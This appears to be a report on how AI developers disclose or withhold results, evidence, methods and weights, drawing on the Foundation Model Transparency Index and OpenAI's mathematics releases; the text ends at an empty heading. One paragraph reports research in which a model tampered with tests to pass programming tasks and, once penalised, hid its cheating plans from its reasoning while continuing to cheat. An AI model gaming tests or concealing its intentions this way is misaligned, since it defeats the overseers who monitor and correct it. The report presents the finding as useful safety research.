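# Tiered disclosure by AI developers: what they publish, what they withhold, and what outsiders can check

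## What can an AI developer disclose, and to whom?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results, many with proofs that a computer can check. It did not release the model that found them, and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* only that it was "working to responsibly release" it.

Tiered disclosure means disclosing different amounts about different lines of research, or to different audiences. A line of research is a body of work inside one company with its own aims and outputs, such as mathematics, protein structure or the training of language models. The word "open" is hard to apply to a whole company because it may publish nearly everything about one project and almost nothing about the next. A more exact description includes what the company disclosed, to whom and when.

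### What there is to disclose

A result is a finding, such as a theorem, the predicted shape of a protein, or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The evidence is whatever lets other people judge whether the result is right. A company can announce a result without releasing the evidence. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three more mathematical results and, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, released its model's output for two of them. The third concerned Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and the company withheld its 1,147-page proof.

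Procedure means how the company got the result: which model it used, with what prompts (the instructions typed into the model) and tools, how many attempts it made, what the computing cost and how much people helped. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI complied only in part for its October release. It gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, but neither the prompts nor the figure for each problem, as Engadget noted in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A few results could have taken much longer than the average while many took less.

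A company that reports ten solved problems may have tried ten or ten thousand, so readers need to know how many it tried to judge its model. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of a public challenge called First Proof and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so readers knew the total. In August it published solutions to ten other problems at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. For its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems, a figure that Free Press Journal took from the repository in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of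 Technology, wants the unsolved problems themselves, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A list of those problems would show what kinds of mathematics the model fails at, which can't be learned from the success rate alone.

A company can disclose a model in two main ways. It can publish the weights (the numbers set during training), which lets anyone with enough hardware run a copy. Or it can sell access, so that users send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from black-box access, where outsiders see only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where they see the internals. It cites an argument that evaluations with black-box access alone can "produce misleading results". Deeper access also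 carries risks for the developer. Researchers have shown that a model's raw output scores are enough to work out the width of its internal layers, although Reuel and colleagues doubt that this is a practical threat.

The last thing a developer can disclose is the training method, which covers the data, the architecture (the design of the network), the computing power and the learning algorithm. Each of these has many smaller parts that can be disclosed separately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 items, 34 of which concern the resources used to build the model. These include the five largest sources of licensed data, the hardware for the final training run and the release of code that others could use to train the model. The companies averaged about 41 out of 100, and training data and computing power were among the topics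 on which they disclosed least.

### Audiences and timing

A developer can disclose any of these things to the public, to experts it chooses, to auditors, to regulators or to customers. What an audience gains depends on what it is allowed to do with the material. A customer can ask a model questions but learns little about how the company built it. An auditor may see far more under a confidentiality agreement but be allowed to report only a conclusion.

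Giving access only to selected experts raises the question of who selects them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have each pledged $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that will give some researchers access to their models, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, asked why the companies should decide who gets these tools and on what criteria. He contrasted this with CERN, where a research board advised by scientific committees allocates access to the particle accelerator. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that no institution in Romania, her native country, can apply. Bridson accepted that some secrecy is legitimate, for instance about a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce.

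When a company shows its evidence to a few people, everyone else learns only that those people were satisfied. Five outside physicists were given the Yang-Mills proof and declared on 10 November that the model had established what OpenAI said it had. Their assurance was useful, but narrower than "satisfied" suggests. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the computer-checkable version of the proof matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

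A company can also choose when to release each item. OpenAI announced the Yang-Mills claim on 26 October, the committee had published the computer code by 10 November, and the long manuscript followed about a month after the announcement. The physicists defended the wait by saying that such an important claim needed careful checking before anyone distributed it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, objected that a month of secrecy left specialists no way to challenge claims already in circulation. The objection is stronger, because the embargo covered the proof but not the publicity. If OpenAI had also kept quiet about the result until the physicists finished, the wait would have hindered outside critics much less.

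When companies withhold something, they usually say "not yet" rather than "never", and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference for a long time. At the end of November, Infobae still described the model behind the October results as not public.

### One company, three research lines

The grid below describes an invented company, Fennimore AI. Each cell gives the widest audience that receives the item, and when.

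| | Mathematics | Protein structure | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Public, at once | Public, at once | Public, at once |
| Evidence | Public, at once (checkable proofs) | Public, after six months (journal article) | Auditors, before launch (test transcripts) |
| Procedure | Chosen experts, after three months | Public, after six months | Regulator, at launch |
| Failed attempts | Never | Public, after six months | Never |
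| Model | Never | Public, after six months (weights) | Customers, at launch (paid access) |
| Training method | Never | Public, after six months | Never |

Fennimore can truthfully call itself an open company, citing its protein work, while a critic who cites the bottom row can truthfully call it secretive. Someone who reads only announcements sees just the top row, where the three lines look identical.

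The mathematics group publishes better evidence than the language-model group but gives nobody its model. The language-model group sells its model to any customer and shows the evidence for its scores only to auditors. Developers therefore can't be ranked simply from open to closed, and which arrangement is preferable depends on what an outsider wants to find out.

### Verification, reproduction and replication

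Outsiders can test a finding in three ways. Verification means checking that a result is correct, which may not require knowing how it was found. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the output is the same. Replication means independently getting the same result by following the stated procedure, usually with new code and sometimes with new data.

The literature uses "reproducible" and "replicable" inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, reserves "reproducible" for the same data and the same tools, and "replicable" for different data. The Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, which appear in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), both involve a different team, and differ in whether that team uses the same experimental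 setup. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes the opposite usage, in which "replicability" means regenerating published results from the authors' own code and data. A company's statement that its work is "reproducible" therefore means little unless the company also says what it has shared.

A factorisation can be checked without knowing how it was found. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 would take a long time by hand, but checking the pair 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a new algorithm, a lucky guess or someone else's work, so a company could publish them, keep everything else secret and still convince readers.

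Computer-checked proofs are similar. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code without an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians still had to work out the ideas in the proof over the following months.

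Multiplying the factors cannot test a claim about how the model found them, however. If the company adds that its model succeeded at the first attempt and without help, the product will be the same even if that is false, and only people who can run the model can try to replicate the result. OpenAI made a claim of this type in October, when it said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advised treating such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. He did not dispute the theorems on that ground.

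A benchmark score is useful only as evidence about the model that produced the answers. If Fennimore reports that its language model answered 870 of 1,000 questions correctly and publishes the answers, an outsider with the answer key can check the score, but can't confirm that the model wrote the answers or that the company didn't choose the best of twenty runs. Paid access helps because customers can ask the model the same questions, provided they get the same model that Fennimore tested. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 model did worse than the preview version it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Reuel and colleagues add that companies often replace hosted models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat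 even their own experiments.

Rerunning the same code on the same data is likely to produce the same output, but *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns that errors or biases in the code, the data or the description can leave that output wrong. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) mentions a 2018 replication of work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The replicators found that the random seed (the starting value for the program's chance choices) and the scale of the rewards significantly changed the apparent improvement. Somebody who reran the original scripts with the original seed could have got the original figures without noticing either effect.

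### Why open weights are not disclosed methods

When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders get a working copy. They can keep one fixed version for as long as they like, run it on any questions, alter it and study its internals. Publishing the weights of Fennimore's language model would let anyone with the hardware check its score of 870.

Outsiders still could not simply read off from the weights how Fennimore made the model, including which books and web pages went into the training data, what the company filtered out or how much computing it used. This missing information matters even for the score that outsiders can now check. If some of the 1,000 questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a rerun would still produce 870. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

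Their index scores open weights, access to training code, and data that others could replicate as separate items, and the totals show that publishing weights does not guarantee the other two. Among developers whose flagship models are open, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, below the mean for all 13 companies, open and closed. The totals are only a rough guide here, since they also count matters such as usage policies. They also partly reflect cooperation, since companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, and the researchers had to collect the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Still, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba could hardly average so low if publishing weights brought the rest with it.

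A company can also do the reverse, describing its data and training in detail but withholding the weights. Others can then replicate the model if they have enough computing power. Few outside industry do, because private companies now have far more of it than other researchers, as Reuel and colleagues point out. Readers also have to trust that the company trained the model as described. Reuel and colleagues consider how to verify a training procedure an open question. One protocol they discuss, for proving which data went into a model, requires the developer to give the verifier its training data, weights and code.

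## How does openness differ between one company's research lines?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclose as unevenly as the fictional Fennimore AI. Each has published research that outsiders can use but withholds much of what it knows about training its best commercial models. Openness often varies between departments. It can also vary within a single paper, which may explain an experiment in full but omit basic facts about the model used.

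### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made its name with published research such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. According to a summary of that report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and was meant to stop competitors from benefiting. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 before the end of that year, so a six-month delay can last for most of a model's time as the company's flagship.

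Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had withheld other papers entirely, some showing weak performance by Google's own models and some exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The company wanted to avoid appearing "hostile" to its rivals, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Blocking papers because of their findings does more damage than delaying them. Suppose DeepMind's researchers compare Gemini with a rival on ten tasks, write a paper on each, and find that Gemini loses on four. If the company delays all ten papers by six months, readers get an accurate picture late. If it blocks the four papers that report losses, readers see Gemini win every published comparison and can't tell from those papers that any are missing.

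The evidence for this is decent but narrow. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The many other outlets that carried the story repeated the same interviews, so they add no confirmation. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. Both sides agree that the rules changed, but it is disputed whether the company suppressed particular papers for the reasons alleged. The Financial Times also cited a person close to DeepMind, who denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities.

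DeepMind still publishes a lot about risk. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March 2025 framework for evaluating how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks and an April paper on building artificial general intelligence safely, published the same month as the Financial Times story. In December, the company's researchers published an analysis of a future in which many limited AI agents together do what none could do alone.

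Google's reports on individual models have been less reliable. When it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google did better with Gemini 3, publishing a report at launch on how it had tested the model against its thresholds for severe risk and why it considered release safe. It also obtained assessments from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research.

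None of this reveals how Google trains Gemini. The science teams have also withheld code, as when they published AlphaFold 3 without it in 2024.

Google does not appear to have lifted the embargo since. Nolan's article of August 2026 still describes the tighter rules as affecting recruitment. It cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, on hiring for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of those hires was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki suggests that the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing is poor evidence for that, because rivals were offering large sums over the same period. The five current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed about the departures pointed to poaching, low morale, frustration at Google's position and the appeal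 of shares in companies about to go public. Still, a researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some researchers left because of the rules.

Two later events could affect what DeepMind discloses. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers feared Google was absorbing the laboratory, but a spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. That autumn, researchers in Britain protested against a contract clause forbidding them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google removed the lifelong part for new employees and told staff it would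 not enforce the clause against people who leave, but left existing contracts unchanged. Although the clause concerns what staff say rather than what they publish, it matters for disclosure because almost everything the public knows about the blocked papers came from people who were willing to talk to a newspaper.

### Anthropic

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic distinguished capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable, from alignment research, which aims to make them behave as people intend. The company said it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in that area. It does publish safety research, in the hope that other developers will use it.

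Anthropic both publishes and withholds information within a single paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes millions of internal patterns found in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which corresponded to recognisable concepts. One pattern became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When researchers artificially strengthened that pattern, Claude began to claim to be the bridge. The paper explains the technique at length, but Anthropic disclosed neither the size of Claude 3 Sonnet nor its weights.

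Outsiders can therefore test whether the technique works in general, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it revealed about Claude. In 2025 Anthropic made such testing easier by helping to release free software for tracing the internal steps behind a model's answer. The software works on open-weight models such as Gemma, a family of smaller models from Google.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of the contrast. In Wan and colleagues' breakdown, Anthropic earned four of the five points for describing the safeguards it trained into Claude 4 and every point for explaining how the model should behave, but none of the five for disclosing the properties of its training data and none of the nine for disclosing computing power.

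Anthropic's stated reason explains only some of what it withheld. Publishing a new training technique could help competitors build more capable models, but it is harder to see how publishing the amount of water used in training could. Anthropic disclosed nothing about water, energy or carbon emissions. Nine other companies in the index disclosed nothing about them either, so the omission may have more to do with industry habit than with Anthropic's policy on capabilities.

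Anthropic is unusually open about how people use its models. It has released findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks for which people use Claude, and Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area. Neither subject is clearly safety or capabilities research, so the company's 2023 policy gives little indication of how much it would publish on either.

### Meta

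Meta's reputation for openness rests mainly on Llama, a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. For a time, the company also described their training fairly fully. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models reported that the largest was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it did not list the sources of the text.

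Meta began explaining less about its models before it stopped releasing their weights. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Meta still disclosed some facts, including the size of the training data and an estimate of 1,999 tons of greenhouse-gas emissions, but it earned one of the index's five points for risks and none of the five for safeguards. Users could download, run and alter Llama 4, but Meta told them less about its risks than Anthropic told paying customers about Claude's.

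In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights closed. Outsiders therefore did not get a fixed copy that they could test without Meta's cooperation, the main thing Llama had given them.

The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had also begun requiring additional review before scientists at FAIR, its long-standing laboratory for fundamental research, could publish. This review could be a formality or could work like DeepMind's. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because a paper that fails review leaves no public trace.

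Meta has been much more open with its computer vision research than with Llama, its family of language models. In 2023 it released the weights, code and 11 million training images for Segment Anything, a model that outlines the objects in a picture. Researchers could then study how the data had shaped the model, which they have never been able to do with Llama.

### OpenAI outside mathematics

OpenAI has itself reported how little it discloses about its commercial models. The index asks developers to report what they disclose on each item, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answers for o3, its flagship model of early 2025. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to questions about the size of the training data and the computing power, hardware, energy and time used. It earned one point on the first 29 items, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website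 owners can block it.

Some of the other answers give little information. When asked how it had acquired its data, OpenAI replied that it had trained o3 on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. The scorers gave this no point because it left the exact methods unclear. To earn the point, OpenAI would have had to name which of several specific methods it used, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with another model.

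OpenAI said more about the models it gave away. In August 2025 it released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss, and stated that training the larger one had taken 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, processors that AI developers commonly use. It gave no equivalent figure for o3, though it can evidently measure computing power and is sometimes willing to publish it. It disclosed little more than before about the training data, which it said consisted of trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge.

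OpenAI has also published alignment research that reflects badly on its own models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks during training, for example by tampering with the tests, and often wrote its plans to cheat in its private reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. The finding was useful to other developers, who might have tried the same penalty. As with Anthropic's paper on Claude, though, outsiders could not rerun the experiment on the same model.

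OpenAI's economic research, which covers how people use ChatGPT and how AI may affect jobs, has been more contentious. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, and that at least two members of the research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid difficult subjects, but that it was responsible for the technology it released and should build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesperson said the team's analysis was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits, and that its scope had widened since OpenAI hired a chief economist.

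The allegation resembles the one against DeepMind. In both cases, people who had worked at the company said it favoured convenient findings, the company defended its research in general terms, and outsiders could not settle the matter without seeing the unpublished work. Other economists can partly fill the gap with government employment statistics, but these can't replace the records of what people ask ChatGPT to do, which only OpenAI holds in full. OpenAI handled mathematics differently, publishing proofs but withholding the model that wrote them.

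### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure

To compare companies on a single scale, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT choose one flagship model from each company and ask the index's 100 yes-or-no questions about it, each worth one point. Besides the 34 questions on resources, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

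Each question has a fairly exact standard. To get the point for data size, a company must give the amount to one significant figure, separately for text, images and other types of material. A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information, for instance if it rents computers and the owner won't tell it how much energy they used.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. An AI agent helped by searching for information the researchers had missed. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

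The average for 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Individual companies moved in different directions, as the following scores show.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Weights of the 2025 flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Open |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Closed |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Open |
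| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Closed |

Much of the fall in the average has causes other than declining openness, including changes to the test. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several questions harder. In 2024 a company could get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI therefore reports the fall "with this change in criteria in mind".

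The set of companies also changed. Four of the thirteen were new, and all four scored below the average. They were DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, the last two tied for the lowest score at 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49. The other nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by roughly six points, compared with seventeen overall. The harder questions could explain even that smaller drop.

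The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its 37-point drop. Meta submitted a report in both years, so a missing report can't explain its 29-point drop.

Some developers did disclose less, however, in ways that changes to the test cannot explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that still scored well overall, published the computing power, energy use and emissions for its 2024 model but withheld all three for the next one. Meta's missing technical report is another example. The industry probably did become somewhat more secretive between 2024 and 2025, but we cannot tell by how much from the two averages.

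The comparison between subjects is more reliable because it uses the same questions and companies within a single year. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. They scored much higher on their rules for acceptable use (69%) and on safeguards for the businesses that build products with their models (75%). Companies readily publish material that customers need or that protects the company in a dispute, but they disclose much less about the data and computing power that went into a model, or about its use and impact.

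Outsiders may be unable to check what companies publish, even when they publish a lot. Twelve of the thirteen companies reported tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before releasing their model and published the results when they released it, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable.

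IBM's score of 95 suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, let outside parties inspect its training data, and estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, a small sum in this industry. A company that spends far more on a model may believe it has more to lose by explaining it. But cost doesn't fully explain why Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for resources, since a company gets one of those points just for naming whoever supplies its computers.

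The index scores each company on a single flagship model, which limits its use for comparing research lines. Anthropic gets no credit for its interpretability papers, Meta none for Segment Anything and Google none for AlphaFold. A company could publish all its scientific work and still score badly, or score well while blocking papers that embarrassed it. Stanford CRFM still presents the December 2025 edition as the current one, so the index does not yet cover 2026 models such as Muse Spark.

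The table below puts the four companies' research lines side by side.

| Company | Safety research | Other research | Commercial language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Publishes papers on advanced AI and cyber risks; published a risk report with Gemini 3 | Published AlphaFold 3 at first without code | Sells access to Gemini; delays or blocks some sensitive papers, according to staff |
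| Anthropic | Publishes interpretability and alignment methods; withholds the Claude models studied | Publishes findings on how people use Claude | Sells access to Claude; withholds data size and computing power |
| Meta | Disclosed little about the risks of Llama 4 | Released the weights, code and images for Segment Anything | Released Llama's weights; keeps Muse Spark's closed |
| OpenAI | Publishes alignment papers, including unflattering ones; withholds the models studied | Publishes economic research, selectively according to former staff; publishes proofs but not the model behind them | Withheld the data size and computing power for o3; released the weights and chip-hours for gpt-oss |

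## What did OpenAI publish and withhold in its mathematics programme?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's mathematical announcements moved from answers in a school competition to claims about problems that had been open for decades. Each result depended at least partly on a model that the public could not use at the time of the announcement. Outsiders nearly always received a proof, though sometimes late. The releases differed in how easily people could check the proof and how much OpenAI explained about its origin.

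### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's problems within the students' time limits and without the internet or other tools. Its score of 35 out of 42 would have earned a gold medal. Three former medallists engaged by OpenAI graded the proofs and reached a unanimous verdict, according to Greenbot's *AI reaches human-level math reasoning at IMO 2025* (2025). OpenAI also published the solutions on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), so other mathematicians could regrade them.

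OpenAI said much less about its method. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, attributed the result to "new experimental general-purpose techniques" and gave no technical details. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked how the model's architecture differed from its predecessors', what each problem had cost and what form the training data took. The Decoder found that OpenAI had disclosed none of this. Alexander Wei, who led the team behind the model, said the company would not release it or anything similar in the coming months.

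The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was harder to judge because its ten problems came from current research, and only specialists could tell whether a long proof was correct. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. Six days later it wrote that at least five had a high chance of being correct, but that it no longer believed a sixth, its answer to problem 2, was correct.

OpenAI disclosed more about its procedure this time. It explained that its researchers had tried the problems on successive versions of a model still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later ones solved at least three more. The researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after expert feedback. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems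 they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like", and added an appendix of examples meant to simulate the researchers' exchanges with the models. Readers could therefore tell that people had helped, but not how much help each proof had needed.

OpenAI took a more traditional route with a physics result that month. The result was a formula for an amplitude involving gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. GPT-5.2, a model already on sale, proposed the formula, an internal model proved it, and the paper's human authors verified it. One of them, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger, had visited OpenAI in January to put a difficult problem to its in-house system, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). *About the OpenAI Amplitudes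 Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4 gravitons, compares the models' contribution to that of students on similar papers, who often spend their time looking for a neat formula and a way to generalise it. Outsiders could not run the internal model, but they could at least question authors who understood the physics.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that it credited to a model alone. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, as *n* grows, the maximum falls below *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture during an evaluation by the company. The mathematicians Tim Gowers and Will Sawin checked the argument, according to TensorFeed, and Sawin then strengthened it to show that the number of pairs can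 grow like *n* to the power 1.014.

OpenAI published the proof but not the model, and other mathematicians were still able to build on the proof. By August the company had listed five further papers, including one that disproves a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Mathematicians had less evidence for judging how the model found the proof. OpenAI said the model had solved the problem autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but nobody outside the company could repeat the run.

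### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten open problems. One result sets a limit on how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions. Another shows that a problem connected with new forms of encryption is hard to solve even approximately.

OpenAI released each argument both in a 249-page paper and as files in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalisation. With First Proof, readers had to wait for specialists to judge the attempts, whereas anyone with a computer could run the Lean files at once.

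OpenAI also released, for each solution, what *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls a model's narration of its thinking process. A narration is less informative than the thinking itself. Willison notes that the model wrote it afterwards from its reasoning traces (the working notes it produces before answering), which OpenAI did not publish. Henry Yuen is a computer scientist whose own paper was the starting point for one of the ten proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he calls that proof's narration "interesting but opaque" because it states the problem and then leaps by intuition to the crucial step. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still would not know why anyone would have tried that approach.

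OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000. Willison understood this as the cost of each solution, while noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) took it as the cost of all ten. OpenAI's announcement gives the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which means all ten together, or about $200 each on average.

That figure covers finding the solutions but not writing the manuscripts, translating the proofs into Lean or working on problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI also priced the tokens at what customers paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a different model had done the work. A customer could use the figure to estimate what a similar quantity of text would cost, but it does not show what OpenAI spent.

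According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the model was an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Of the programme's unreleased models, Astra had the shortest documented wait between the results and a public version. After the release, mathematicians could try the ten problems on Astra themselves, but they didn't have OpenAI's prompts and had no guarantee that the public version matched the internal one.

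OpenAI was also unusually clear about what its staff and its model had each contributed. The staff had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and took responsibility for their correctness. The company said that the model had produced the arguments and that presenting them as human work would be misleading.

### Navier–Stokes, announced before the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each in 2000, and by September 2026 it had recognised a solution to only one.

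OpenAI announced on a press call that an internal model had resolved the problem, before anyone outside the company had seen the proof. On 8 September, it published a write-up, a paper and a Lean formalisation. According to these documents, a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time if a smooth external force acts on it. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports far more detail about computing than OpenAI had given in earlier releases. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task and exchange messages) ran at the same time for about 88 hours between 1 and 5 September. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens. Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. OpenAI said the computing cost millions of dollars, so few organisations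 could afford to repeat the attempt even if they had the model.

Outsiders did not have the system. OpenAI did not name it, but described it as significantly more capable than Astra, which the company had just begun to sell. Outsiders could use the Lean files to verify the theorem, although researchers later found that the code and the paper contained different proofs.

Later in September OpenAI made a larger claim and disclosed even less about it. It said an internal model had settled over 100 old questions across most of mathematics, but did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained about the lack of detail. Until October they could not check the claim or know whether OpenAI had already solved the problems they were working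 on.

### The release of 6 October

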